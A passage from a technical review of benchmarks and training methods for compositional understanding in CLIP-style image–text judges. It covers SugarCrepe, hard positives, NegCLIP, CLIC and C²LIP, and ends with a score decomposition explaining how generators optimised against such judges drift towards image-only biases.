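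The original NegCLIP beats the control, which was fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives, by 25.5 points on the old-style swaps, but by 4.5 points on the new swaps and only 0.6 on the new replacements. Most of NegCLIP's 12-point lead over CLIP on the new swaps therefore comes from ordinary fine-tuning on COCO.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP learned to exploit artefacts in the old captions. Results from the version trained only on replacements support this. Each of its wrong captions contained a new word, so it never had to use word order in training, yet its accuracy was 21 points above the control's on old-style swaps and 4 points above it on new ones. A model that had learned to recognise which captions sound wrong would produce this pattern. Artefacts probably don't explain the whole drop from 25.5 to 4.5 points, though, because sensible wrong captions tend to be closer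 to what the picture shows, which may make the new questions harder. A small model that Hsieh and colleagues trained from scratch with swaps kept 8 points of a 32-point gain on the new questions.

SugarCrepe balances only two cues, as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge, and caption length is not one of them. Some of its questions make the wrong caption by adding a detail to the true one, so a judge that always preferred the shorter caption would get nearly all of these right. When the added detail is an attribute, DAC-LLM scores 97.7% and CLIP scores 68.8%. Nobody seems to have tested how much of that difference comes from length.

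A preference for natural or short captions can raise a judge's score on SugarCrepe, but it does not help the judge choose among images for a single prompt, which BiVLC requires.

### Accepting harmless changes

A judge that has learned to reject altered captions should still accept an alteration that keeps the meaning. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. They took cases from ARO and VL-Checklist, each with an image, a true caption and a hard negative. They then added a hard positive, a caption altered just as slightly but with the same meaning. The set covers 56,191 images.

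Of these, 28,748 test swaps. ARO's wrong captions swap only the adjectives, while the hard positives swap the whole phrases, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat". The other 27,443 test replacements, using synonyms Kamath and colleagues chose by hand for 14 common relations and 24 attributes. For "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative replaces "next to" with "far from", and the hard positive replaces it with "near".

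Let *c*<sup>+</sup> be the hard positive. Original accuracy is the share of cases with *s*(*x*, *c*) > *s*(*x*, *c*<sup>−</sup>), as in the older benchmarks. Augmented accuracy requires both correct captions to beat the wrong one:

$$s(x,c)>s(x,c^-)\quad\text{and}\quad s(x,c^+)>s(x,c^-)$$

Brittleness is the share of cases in which the wrong caption lands between the two correct ones:

$$s(x,c)>s(x,c^-)>s(x,c^+)\quad\text{or}\quad s(x,c^+)>s(x,c^-)>s(x,c)$$

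Three captions can be ranked in six orders. Two orders meet the first condition, two meet the second, and the other two put the wrong caption first, so random scores would give 33.3% on each measure. The table gives percentages for judges made from the same CLIP model. Kamath and colleagues trained the judges in the last two rows themselves.

| Judge | Replaced: original | Augmented | Brittle | Swapped: original | Augmented | Brittle |
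|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 | 72.4 | 61.6 | 20.8 |
| SVLC with paraphrases | 64.3 | 45.0 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 45.4 | 22.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| Hard negatives | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 74.3 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 73.2 | 61.1 | 22.9 |

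Two annotators agreed on the right ranking in 97% of a sample of replacement cases and in all of the swap cases, so the questions are easy for people.

Every judge does worse when it also has to accept the hard positive. NegCLIP falls from 70.9% to 56.7% on swaps, and DAC-LLM from 87.6% to 48.9% on replacements. CLIP falls too, so the gain over CLIP is more informative than the fall. NegCLIP's gain shrinks from 10.4 points to 7.1 on swaps, and DAC-LLM's from 26 points to 2.1 on replacements.

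We can also calculate from these figures what DAC-LLM's training changed. The wrong caption outscores both correct ones in 30% of replacement cases with CLIP, but in only 11% with DAC-LLM. However, the share of cases with a fully correct ranking rose by only 2 points, while the share of brittle cases rose by 17. In nearly all of DAC-LLM's brittle cases (38.7 of the 40.1 points), the original caption outscores the wrong one but the synonymous caption does not.

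Kamath and colleagues explain this as alteration detection. Every altered caption in training is wrong, so the loss always lowers its score. The judge can reach a low loss by checking whether a caption roughly fits the image and lowering the score if the wording looks altered, without learning which alterations change the meaning.

The average scores on replacement cases fit this account. For each judge, the table gives the mean cosine similarity between the image and each type of caption.

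| Judge | Original caption | Hard negative | Hard positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.229 |
| DAC-LLM | 0.160 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 0.232 | 0.220 | 0.231 |

DAC-LLM leaves a gap more than three times as large as CLIP's between the scores of the original caption and the wrong one, but on average it scores the harmless synonym below the wrong word. It also scores correct captions much lower than CLIP does, 0.160 against 0.234. A uniform drop would not change any ranking, but it would change which pairs pass a fixed threshold. For example, the cut-off of 0.28 that LAION-5B used with CLIP would discard far more correct pairs if it were applied to DAC-LLM's scores.

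Alteration detection explains NegCLIP's failures on swaps less convincingly. When NegCLIP is brittle there, the reversed caption loses in 14.2% of all cases and the original in 12.2%, so neither is clearly favoured. This makes sense because "the open door and the crouched cat" does not look altered. NegCLIP seems unable to rank these captions reliably, rather than marking down the reversed one as altered.

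Kamath and colleagues also report that oversensitivity transfers from one type of alteration to the other, but their evidence is weak. Judges trained on replacements had an average brittleness of 23.2% on swaps, compared with 21.7% for CLIP, and judges trained on swaps were less brittle than CLIP on replacements.

Some of the synonyms are unusual or inexact. About four fifths of the attribute cases replace an ordinary colour with a fancier word, such as "ebony" for black or "sapphire" for blue, and "sapphire" covers fewer shades than "blue". Among the relations, "above" becomes "on top of", which does not work for a cloud above a hill. These word choices may therefore explain some of the lost accuracy. However, CLIP was tested with the same synonyms, and its accuracy on replacements fell by 15 points, compared with 39 for DAC-LLM.

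Like the older benchmarks, the test can also reward a judge that simply favors plausible sentences, even on augmented accuracy. Its wrong captions for swaps are the ARO captions that Vera can identify 83% of the time without an image, and its hard positives are as plausible as the original captions. This may be part of the reason SVLC and DAC-LLM keep their whole gain of about 12 points on swaps.

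### Training on harmless changes

If the problem is that every altered caption in training is wrong, the obvious remedy is to include some that are right. Kamath and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 to rewrite COCO captions without changing their meaning, either by using a synonym or by reordering parts joined by "and". With the original captions and one hard negative for each, this gave 1,775,259 training captions. The loss combined the ordinary batch loss, a separate loss for each hard negative, and a third term for the hard positive.

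Adding hard positives to the training raised augmented accuracy slightly, from 55.7% to 58.0% on replacements and from 60.5% to 61.1% on swaps. The judge is still about 39 points behind people on both. Only attributes improved, from 60.8% to 67.7%, while relations fell from 52.6% to 51.9%. Kamath and colleagues noticed that the language model replaced nouns more often than adjectives and hardly ever replaced relations, but balancing the data made no significant difference.

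The judge learns a narrow tolerance. A version trained only on swaps, both harmful and harmless, reached 61.9% on swaps but 51.6% on replacements. A version trained only on replacements reached 59.0% and 55.6%. The balance between hard positives and hard negatives also matters. Trained on hard positives alone, the judge learned that alterations never change the meaning and scored 49.8% on replacements and 51.2% on swaps. Accuracy rose as Kamath and colleagues increased the weight on hard negatives, but brittleness on replacements was slightly higher at full weight than at zero weight.

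Loose paraphrases do not have the same effect. SVLC with paraphrases had about the same augmented accuracy on replacements as SVLC without them, but its accuracy on swaps was 16 points lower. Brittleness on replacements fell from 39.9% to 29.8% in Kamath and colleagues' figures, although they say that the paraphrases increased oversensitivity. The paraphrases mainly weakened the judge's ability to reject wrong captions.

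A second test changes the wording more freely. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) adds another correct caption to 4,757 SugarCrepe questions. If the original caption is "A tractor and two boats beside the water", the new one might be "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The wrong caption uses "far from" but keeps most of the original's words. The language model Mistral-7B wrote the new captions, a second copy of it checked that the meaning was the same, and two experts corrected the remaining errors. The passing rule is the same as for augmented accuracy. The test penalises a judge that compares wording instead of meaning, because the wrong caption is worded more like the original than the second correct caption is.

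The test, SugarCrepe++, is harder for some retrained judges than the single-word synonyms were. Peleg and colleagues found that DAC-LLM, which gets 89.4% of SugarCrepe's replacement questions right, passes only 53.7% of those in SugarCrepe++, while CLIP passes 69.5%. On swaps, DAC-LLM passes 32.2%, no better than guessing, and CLIP passes 45.7%. NegCLIP does better than CLIP on both, passing 70.5% of replacements and 56.4% of swaps. The results of both tests therefore indicate that NegCLIP's improvement on swaps is partly real and that DAC-LLM's improvement on replacements mostly is not.

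### Keeping CLIP's general ability

Across the 17 pretrained models that Hsieh and colleagues tested, SugarCrepe accuracy rises with ImageNet accuracy, with correlations of 0.75 or more for every type of change. Retraining on hard negatives often raises SugarCrepe accuracy but lowers ImageNet accuracy. A judge that has become worse at recognising objects may overrate images that CLIP would have scored low, so a search could find new errors in place of the ones that retraining fixed.

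Fine-tuning can lower accuracy even without hard negatives. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning CLIP on COCO captions alone lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 63.3% to 53.2%. Accuracy was 50.4% when hard negatives were added and 49.9% when hard positives were added too. About four fifths of the loss with hard negatives therefore came from the narrow training data or the fine-tuning method. These figures contradict Kamath and colleagues' claim that their models improved without losing overall performance.

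Estimates for the same judge also vary between papers. *No Hard Negatives Required* reports an ImageNet accuracy of 55.7% for NegCLIP, about five points below Peleg and colleagues' figure, although the two papers agree on CLIP's accuracy, so comparisons between methods are safest within a single paper.

Hu and colleagues try to prevent the loss during training. Their method, DeGLA, is the one with slowly updated copies of the encoders. If *f* is the trained image encoder and *f*\* its copy, each step updates the copy by

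$$f^{*}\leftarrow\alpha f^{*}+(1-\alpha)f,\qquad \alpha=0.9996$$

so the copy moves 0.04% of the way towards the trained encoder, and the text encoder's copy *g*\* does the same. The self-distillation loss, which keeps the encoders close to their copies, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\sum_i\Big(\lVert f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\rVert^2+\lVert g(c_i)-g^*(c_i)\rVert^2+\sum_k\lVert g(c_{i,k}^-)-g^*(c_{i,k}^-)\rVert^2\Big)$$

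Two further losses train the model on composition. One is a separate loss for each image with its true and altered captions, much like SVLC's pair loss. The other uses only text and trains each caption's vector to stay closer to the copy's vector for the same caption than to the vectors of the altered captions. The table shows how adding these parts changes the average scores, in percent, on ARO's four tasks and on 11 classification datasets.

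| Training | ARO | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 57.4 | 61.0 |
| Hard negatives in the batch loss | 80.8 | 55.4 |
| Both further losses added | 86.2 | 56.9 |
| Self-distillation added (DeGLA) | 86.1 | 58.7 |

Self-distillation recovers 1.8 of the 4.1 points still missing and barely lowers the ARO score. The text-only loss helps about as much. On its own, it raised the classification average from 55.4% to 57.2%, probably because it also ties the captions to the slow copy. With a larger weight on self-distillation, the model keeps more of its general ability but learns less about composition, so Hu and colleagues use a small weight of 0.005.

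Hu and colleagues advertise a 13-point improvement in classification for DeGLA, but this is relative to CE-CLIP, which had fallen to 45.7%. Structure-CLIP had fallen even further, to 43.8%. NegCLIP, with no special protection, scored 58.1%, only 0.6 points below DeGLA. The better argument for DeGLA is that, with a similar drop in classification accuracy, it scores 81.9% on SugarCrepe's swaps, compared with 75.4% for NegCLIP in the same evaluation. However, Hu and colleagues tested composition only on ARO, VALSE and SugarCrepe, none of which includes harmless rewordings, so DeGLA could have the same weakness as DAC-LLM.

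CLIC, the method of Peleg and colleagues, addresses both problems. It is the one that joins two unrelated photographs, swaps a word between their captions and trains only the text encoder. Each joined image also gets four correct captions. The first combines the opening sentences of the two descriptions, the second gives the same sentences in reverse order, and the other two combine later sentences that describe details. All four have to beat the one wrong caption. An extra loss pulls the vectors of the first two together:

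$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert g(p_{i,1})-g(p_{i,2})\rVert$$

Here *m* is the number of joined images in the batch, and *p*<sub>*i*,1</sub> and *p*<sub>*i*,2</sub> are the two versions. Reversing two sentences about unrelated photographs cannot change the meaning, so this produces a hard positive without a language model. In the ablation, the hard negative alone improved the SugarCrepe score but not the SugarCrepe++ score. Adding the correct captions and the second loss then raised the SugarCrepe++ score considerably and lowered the SugarCrepe score slightly, which supports Kamath and colleagues' diagnosis.

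Peleg and colleagues trained CLIC on RedCaps, a web collection, using new and more detailed captions. It passed 76.0% of SugarCrepe++'s replacement tests and 61.5% of its swap tests. ImageNet accuracy fell by only one point, and retrieval on COCO improved, with the right image ranking in the top five for 59.5% of captions, up from 54.6%.

The training data explain some of this. When Peleg and colleagues trained CLIC on COCO, the dataset used to train NegCLIP, it beat NegCLIP by 3 points on replacements but trailed it by 3.5 on swaps.

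In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the field should stop using hard negatives. In their view, judges trained on altered captions learn the rule that produced the alterations, fail when the structure changes slightly, and lose general ability. They trace the problem hard negatives were meant to fix to two causes. A judge can match a long caption to the right image from its words alone, regardless of their order, and the encoders compress everything into one vector before they have had to connect adjectives with nouns.

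Their method, C²LIP, therefore trains on short noun phrases such as "a red couch". Many images in a batch may contain a couch and something red, so the judge has to check whether the couch is what is red. The method starts from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that treats each image–text pair as a separate yes-or-no question. Standard software extracts the noun phrases from each caption, and the text encoder provides a vector *q*<sub>*j*</sub> for each phrase. With *B* images and *K* phrases in the batch, the main loss is

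$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrase}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(\kappa\,f(x_i)\cdot q_j+b)\big)$$

where *z*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if phrase *j* comes from image *i*'s caption and −1 otherwise, σ is the logistic function, and κ and *b* are a learned scale and offset. A second loss uses the phrase to pick out the relevant patches of the image and compares the phrase with those patches only. It adds no parameters, and the finished judge computes its scores exactly as SigLIP does.

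Pham and colleagues trained on CC3M with improved captions. Unlike Peleg and colleagues, they compared their model with SigLIP fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same data. All figures are percentages.

| Test | SigLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | C²LIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 84.1 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 65.8 | 69.7 | 73.1 |
| SugarCrepe++, replaced | 73.8 | 73.5 | 79.7 |
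| SugarCrepe++, swapped | 48.0 | 49.8 | 55.2 |
| COCO retrieval, top five | 78.9 | 80.3 | 82.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.9 | 73.5 |

These gains did not come from hard negatives, and they persist under rewording. They are largest for attributes. On SugarCrepe++, C²LIP passes 66.2% of attribute swaps, compared with 57.2% for the control and 55.0% for NegCLIP.

C²LIP passes only 44.1% of the object swaps, however, barely more than the control's 42.5% and well short of NegCLIP's 51.8%, even though NegCLIP started from a weaker model. A noun phrase shows which adjective belongs to which noun but not who does what to whom, so the judge can learn little about the latter from these phrases. This result is the strongest argument for keeping hard negatives, at least for relations.

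The ablation also gives less support to one half of Pham and colleagues' diagnosis, the compression into one vector, than to the other. The phrase loss raised average SugarCrepe accuracy from 81.7% to 85.3%, but the patch-based loss, which is meant to address the compression, added only 0.3 points.

C²LIP also loses some general ability. Its ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.6 points, while the control, fine-tuned on the same data, lost only 0.2, so most of the drop must come from the method. The narrower fine-tuning data, which Pham and colleagues partly blame, can therefore explain little of it. They also suggest that a judge trained to represent everything in a scene is less suited to naming the single main object, which is more plausible. Accuracy fell most on recognising types of aircraft, from 43.8% to 32.8%.

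The next table gives each method's change, in percentage points, from the model it started with. The CLIP-based rows come from Peleg and colleagues' evaluation, and the SigLIP-based rows from Pham and colleagues'.

| Judge | Starting model | SugarCrepe++, replaced | SugarCrepe++, swapped | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC-LLM | CLIP | −15.8 | −13.5 | −12.2 |
| NegCLIP | CLIP | +1.0 | +10.7 | −2.4 |
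| CLIC, COCO | CLIP | +4.0 | +7.2 | −0.6 |
| CLIC, RedCaps | CLIP | +6.5 | +15.8 | −1.0 |
| C²LIP | SigLIP | +5.9 | +7.2 | −2.6 |

On these figures, CLIC has the strongest evidence of improving composition with little loss elsewhere, and it does use hard negatives. Training on wrong alterations without enough correct ones beside them, together with fine-tuning that moves the encoders too far, is apparently what damages a judge.

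Pham and colleagues object that CLIC does badly on the text-only version of SugarCrepe++, which tests whether the two correct captions are closer to each other than either is to the wrong one. The RedCaps version of CLIC passes 23.1% of swaps on this test, compared with 25.9% for CLIP and 44.8% for NegCLIP. Peleg and colleagues reply, in effect, that comparing captions with images matters more for how people use CLIP. That is a fair answer for a judge, whose score always involves an image, but it doesn't explain why the text vectors got worse while the scores improved.

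CLIC also works on stronger models. It raised the accuracy of CLIPS, a larger and more recent CLIP variant, from 60.6% to 75.1% on SugarCrepe++'s swaps. But on Winoground's task of choosing the right image for each of two captions, the same judge improved only from 16.0% to 17.5%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing.

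## Which errors the training leaves open to a search over images

CLIC's gains on captions hardly carried over to Winoground's image choices, partly because choosing a caption and choosing an image depend on different parts of the score. Training on caption choice can therefore leave errors in image choice untouched.

### Three parts of a score

Su and colleagues define the image-only part of a judge's score as its average over prompts. They treat the remainder as the part that concerns the match between prompt and image. That remainder still contains something that depends on the caption alone, so it helps to split it once more, in the way statisticians split a table into row effects, column effects and interactions. If *s̄* is the average score over all images and captions, then

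$$a(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c}[s(x,c)],\qquad h(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x}[s(x,c)]-\bar{s},\qquad m(x,c)=s(x,c)-a(x)-h(c)$$

and the three parts add up to the score:

$$s(x,c)=a(x)+h(c)+m(x,c)$$

The image-only term *a*(*x*) is high for an image that scores well with any caption, and the caption-only term *h*(*c*) is high for a caption that scores well with any image. The matching term *m*(*x*, *c*) is the remainder, which averages to zero over captions for each image and over images for each caption.

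In the invented example of the two cups, the picture of the red cup scores 0.30 and 0.25 on the two captions, and the picture of the blue one scores 0.32 and 0.36. Averaged over the captions, *a* is 0.275 for the first picture and 0.34 for the second. The matching term *m* is +0.0225 for both correct pairings and −0.0225 for both wrong ones, so this judge does connect the colours with the right objects. It still scores the wrong picture higher for "a red cup on a blue table", because that picture's *a* is higher by 0.065 while its *m* is lower by only 0.045.

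The equations hold whichever captions go into the average, but the choice changes the size of each term. If the captions cover every subject, *a* mostly captures properties such as style or sharpness, and the presence of a cup counts towards *m*. If the captions all mention cups and tables, *a* also includes how clearly the picture shows a cup and a table.

For CLIP, the terms have a simple geometric form. Let *u* and *v* be the image and caption vectors, scaled to length one, and let *ū* and *v̄* be their averages. Then

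$$a(x)=u\cdot\bar{v},\qquad m(x,c)=(u-\bar{u})\cdot(v-\bar{v})$$

The image-only term *a* is the image's similarity to the average caption vector. A method that freezes the image encoder, as CLIC does, can change *a* only by moving that vector.

### Fixed image or fixed prompt

A caption test keeps the image and compares two captions:

$$s(x,c)-s(x,c')=\big[h(c)-h(c')\big]+\big[m(x,c)-m(x,c')\big]$$

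A search keeps the prompt and compares two images:

$$s(x,c)-s(x',c)=\big[a(x)-a(x')\big]+\big[m(x,c)-m(x',c)\big]$$

The image-only term cancels in the first line and the caption-only term in the second. Only *m* affects both.

Vera, the text-only model that scored 83% on ARO's attribute questions, is the limiting case. Its score consists entirely of *h*, so every image ties for a given prompt, and best-of-*n* with Vera as judge would pick an image at random. When a judge gains accuracy by marking down captions that look altered, the gain is of the same kind and would not affect a generator optimised against that judge.

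Reinforcement learning gives the same result. The objective with a KL penalty has a known solution, in which the trained generator produces each image with probability

$$p^{*}(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{s(x,c)/\beta}\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{[a(x)+m(x,c)]/\beta}$$

The factor *e*<sup>*h*(*c*)/β</sup> is the same for every image, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The factor *e*<sup>*a*(*x*)/β</sup> remains and favours the same images for every prompt. If β is 0.01, an image whose *a* is 0.03 higher than another's becomes about 20 times more common relative to it, other things being equal.

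BiVLC provides evidence of a gain in *h*. It pairs each photograph and its caption with a generated image and an altered caption. Miranda and colleagues report percentage accuracy separately for each of the four choices, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Caption for the photograph | Caption for the generated image | Image for the original caption | Image for the altered caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
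| CLIP | 84.3 | 89.5 | 69.2 | 82.8 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | 89.1 | 91.8 | 72.8 | 90.9 |
| NegCLIP | 89.5 | 89.5 | 70.1 | 91.3 |
| CLIP with TROHN-Text | 93.3 | 83.9 | 71.1 | 90.6 |
| CLIP with TROHN-Img | 92.1 | 95.3 | 81.5 | 90.2 |

Compared with plain fine-tuning on COCO, training on TROHN-Text's altered captions raised accuracy at choosing captions by 4 points where the altered caption was wrong, but lowered it by 8 points where the altered caption was right. Accuracy at choosing images fell by less than 2 points for either caption. A judge that had only learned to give altered captions a lower *h* would show this pattern. The altered caption is wrong in every SugarCrepe question, which helps explain why this judge scored 93.4% there.

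### The derivation, and its cost under search

Su and colleagues arrive at the cancellation from the opposite direction, because they want to get rid of *a*. They train judges on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative logarithm of σ(preferred score − other score), where σ is the logistic function. A standard pair has one prompt *c*, a preferred image *x*<sub>*w*</sub> and a rejected image *x*<sub>*l*</sub>. Writing *r* for everything in the score except *a*, which is *h* + *m* in the notation above, the loss is

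$$-\log\sigma\Big(\big[a(x_w)+r(x_w,c)\big]-\big[a(x_l)+r(x_l,c)\big]\Big)$$

The two images usually differ in style and defects as well as in how well they follow the prompt. A judge can lower this loss by learning which images people find attractive, without checking what the images show. Su and colleagues therefore add pairs with one image, a correct prompt *c*<sub>*w*</sub> and an incorrect prompt *c*<sub>*l*</sub>, which they call CrossPairs. The image-only term then appears on both sides and cancels:

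$$-\log\sigma\Big(\big[a(x)+r(x,c_w)\big]-\big[a(x)+r(x,c_l)\big]\Big)=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,c_w)-r(x,c_l)\big)$$

Adding any function *g*(*x*) to *a*(*x*) does not change this loss. They count this as a merit, because the judge cannot lower its loss by scoring attractive pictures higher, and training rewards only its assessment of how well text and image fit.

That is a good reason for including such pairs, but the same invariance has a drawback that the derivation does not cover. This is an inference from the algebra, not one of their results. If *g* can be any function, the loss is equally low for a judge that adds 0.1 to every oversaturated image, or to every image with a certain texture. When a search compares images, that 0.1 counts in full. Training on caption pairs therefore does not limit how much *a* alone can raise an image's score. It may also shift *a* by accident, since the same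 network weights produce both terms and a change in *a* does not affect the loss.

Su and colleagues largely avoid this problem because CrossPairs make up only 24% of their training data. The other 76% are ordinary human preferences between two images for one prompt, which do constrain *a* + *m*. Their additional pairs also seem to improve *m*, since they raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% at choosing between generated images for one prompt. In many of these pairs, such as scenes of geometric shapes with two attributes exchanged, the wrong caption sounds as natural as the right one, so relying on *h* would help a judge little. NegCLIP's training has neither safeguard.

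### A caption test passed and a search failed

Suppose image *x* fits prompt *c*, and image *x*′ fits the near-miss caption *c*′. Suppose also that the retraining lowers every image's score for *c*′ by 0.03, an invented figure.

| Image | *c*, before | *c*′, before | *c*, after | *c*′, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (fits *c*) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| *x*′ (fits *c*′) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

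Before retraining, the judge scores image *x* at 0.31 with the wrong caption, *h*, and 0.30 with the right one, *c*. Retraining lowers only the score with *h*, to 0.28, so the judge now picks the right caption and passes a test such as ARO or SugarCrepe. But for prompt *c*, the wrong image still scores 0.31 and the right one 0.30, so best-of-*n* would return the wrong image.

The bottom row shows how to detect this error. The judge used to score the correct caption for *x*′ above the wrong one, 0.33 to 0.31, but now scores the wrong one higher, 0.31 to 0.30. A test that includes an image for the altered caption would reveal the error even if the judge only had to choose between captions. The fall from 91.8% to 83.9% in BiVLC may be an example of this error.

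Training on caption pairs could also have fixed the search. If it had raised the scores of both correct pairings by 0.01 and lowered those of both wrong ones by 0.01, *x* would score 0.31 for prompt *c* and *x*′ would score 0.30. This changes *m*, so it improves both comparisons. But a loss that uses only the image *x* and the two captions is the same for both solutions, and lowering *h* for every altered caption is probably easier to learn. Miranda and colleagues similarly point out that, for distances between vectors, training with wrong captions alone does not guarantee that a caption ends up closer to its own image than to the wrong image.

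### What NegCLIP's two losses constrain

NegCLIP's row-wise loss depends only on differences within a row, so it has the same invariance as CrossPairs. The separate pair loss in SVLC and the margin losses in CE-CLIP and Structure-CLIP also compare captions for a single image, so they don't limit *a* either.

Only the column-wise loss, which NegCLIP inherits from CLIP, compares images. Its effect on *a* follows from its formula, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not discuss it. Let *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> be image *j*'s share of the denominator for caption *i*. The derivative with respect to that image's *a* is

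$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{col}}}{\partial a(x_j)}=\frac{1}{N\tau}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{ij}-1\Big)$$

The shares for each caption add up to one, so with *N* captions and *N* images the average image has a total of one. Training lowers *a* for images whose total is above one and raises it for images whose total is below one. An image that has a large share of many other images' captions therefore loses its advantage.

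This pressure is weak for images that have little in common. Suppose τ is 0.01, the batch has 1,024 images, and each caption's own image leads all the others by 0.2. If one image's *a* rises by 0.1, it still trails by 0.1 on every other caption. Its share of each is then about 0.00005, or 0.05 summed over all of them, so training does little to counter the rise. But if a similar photograph trails by only 0.02, a rise of 0.03 in its *a* lifts its share from about 12% to 73%. The neighbouring photographs that NegCLIP adds to each batch are therefore the main source of pressure on *a* during its retraining.

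However, these neighbours are all COCO photographs, and the column-wise loss never uses an altered caption. NegCLIP is trained to choose between two similar beach scenes for an ordinary caption, but not between an image of a dog chasing a cat and one of a cat chasing a dog. This training may not carry over to generated images. In BiVLC, NegCLIP was slightly worse at choosing the photograph for the original caption than the judge fine-tuned on COCO without neighbours or altered captions. The two judges come from different training runs, so the small deficit may not be meaningful, but there is no sign of an improvement.

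### What generated images add

Generated negatives can constrain *a* where it matters, but only if the loss compares the right images. Patel and colleagues first trained the judge to pick the photograph that matches each true caption from a set that includes the generated images. This is the kind of comparison a search makes. It improved composition only slightly, and they suggest that the low-level information in images makes them difficult to use as negatives. Every generated image in this loss is also a wrong answer, so a judge can lower the loss by giving all generated images a lower *a*. That would not help a search, where usually all the candidates are generated and a uniform penalty cancels.

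TripletCLIP's final loss omits this comparison. Adding any constant to the score of every generated image leaves every term of the loss unchanged, so a judge could rank every generated image above every photograph without penalty. The constant would also cancel within a search. TripletCLIP has an advantage over NegCLIP here because it compares generated images with one another, which puts some pressure on *a* for the kind of image a search produces. But the images it compares mostly come from unrelated captions, so this pressure is probably weak.

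*PolyGen* (2026), a method for training CLIP-style models entirely on generated images, gives the image generators' drawing errors as the reason for leaving the comparison out. By keeping only the choices between captions, the loss still benefits from the altered text and avoids much of the noise from the images. The paper adds that removing the comparison reduces the gains on compositional benchmarks. Its own results support this only in part:

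| Hard negatives enter training | Loss | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Includes captions choosing between right and wrong images | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| From the start | TripletCLIP-style | 55.8 | 39.2 |
| Gradually | Includes captions choosing between right and wrong images | 55.0 | 38.8 |
| Gradually | TripletCLIP-style | 56.4 | 40.5 |

The full comparison did slightly better in one setting and slightly worse in the other. Both benchmarks keep the image fixed, so neither measures the ability that the omitted comparison would train.

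TROHN-Img and VisMin keep the comparison, and each image is right for one caption and wrong for the other. Favouring all generated images would therefore help with one caption and hurt with the other, so bringing the two values of *a* closer together tends to lower the loss.

The BiVLC scores show how often *a* determines the outcome. If a judge doesn't match both captions to the right images, either it chose the same image for both captions or it got both choices wrong. The percentages below follow from Miranda and colleagues' published accuracies, ignoring ties.

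| Judge | Both images right | Generated image wins twice | Photograph wins twice | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.4 | 30.4 | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | 63.9 | 27.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| NegCLIP | 62.0 | 29.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| CLIP with TROHN-Text | 62.2 | 28.4 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| CLIP with TROHN-Img | 71.8 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 0.2 |

In nearly every failure, one image wins for both captions. With the split averaged over those two captions, this means that the difference in *a* is larger than the difference in *m*. The COCO judge failed to choose the correct image for each caption in 36.1% of cases, but in at least 21.8% of cases it failed this way and still chose the correct caption for each image. That can only happen if *m* favours the correct pairings, so *m* was right but outweighed by *a* in at least 60% of the judge's failures. For NegCLIP the figure is at least 58%.

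Training on altered captions alone did not reduce these failures, but training with generated images did. The share of cases in which the generated image wins twice fell from 27.0% for the COCO judge to 18.3% for TROHN-Img. The generated images in these cases are single images that a generator made in the ordinary way and annotators approved, so the results indicate little about images that a search has optimised.

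### Images unlike those in training

Even a loss that compares images constrains *a* only on the images it includes. A judge will usually give similar images similar scores, so some of this constraint carries over to other images from the same generator. But the loss does not determine *a* for pictures with colours or textures that never occurred in training, and a search will tend to select such pictures if they score well.

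Even judges trained on human preferences between images have this weakness. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that generators trained against the judge HPSv2 tend to produce oversaturated images, and that those trained against UnifiedReward drift towards an unnaturally dark style. An error in *a* would be expected to cause a drift that is much the same whatever the prompt. Adding CLIP's score to HPSv2's reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

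*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator on the CLIP score alone for 400 steps. The CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while scores from two judges of human preference, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. The CLIP score can therefore rise while predicted quality falls, but these results don't identify which term is responsible. Images that follow the prompt more literally but look worse could produce the same figures through *m*.

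One can also remove *a* during the search instead of during training. *Semantic-Relative Preference Optimization*, the method in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), is based on the view that a judge's bias comes mainly from the image side. It adds control words to the prompt to obtain two opposing scores for the same image, and uses both to guide the generator. In the simplest version of this idea, the search maximises a difference:

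$$s(x,c)-s(x,c')=\big[h(c)-h(c')\big]+\big[m(x,c)-m(x,c')\big]$$

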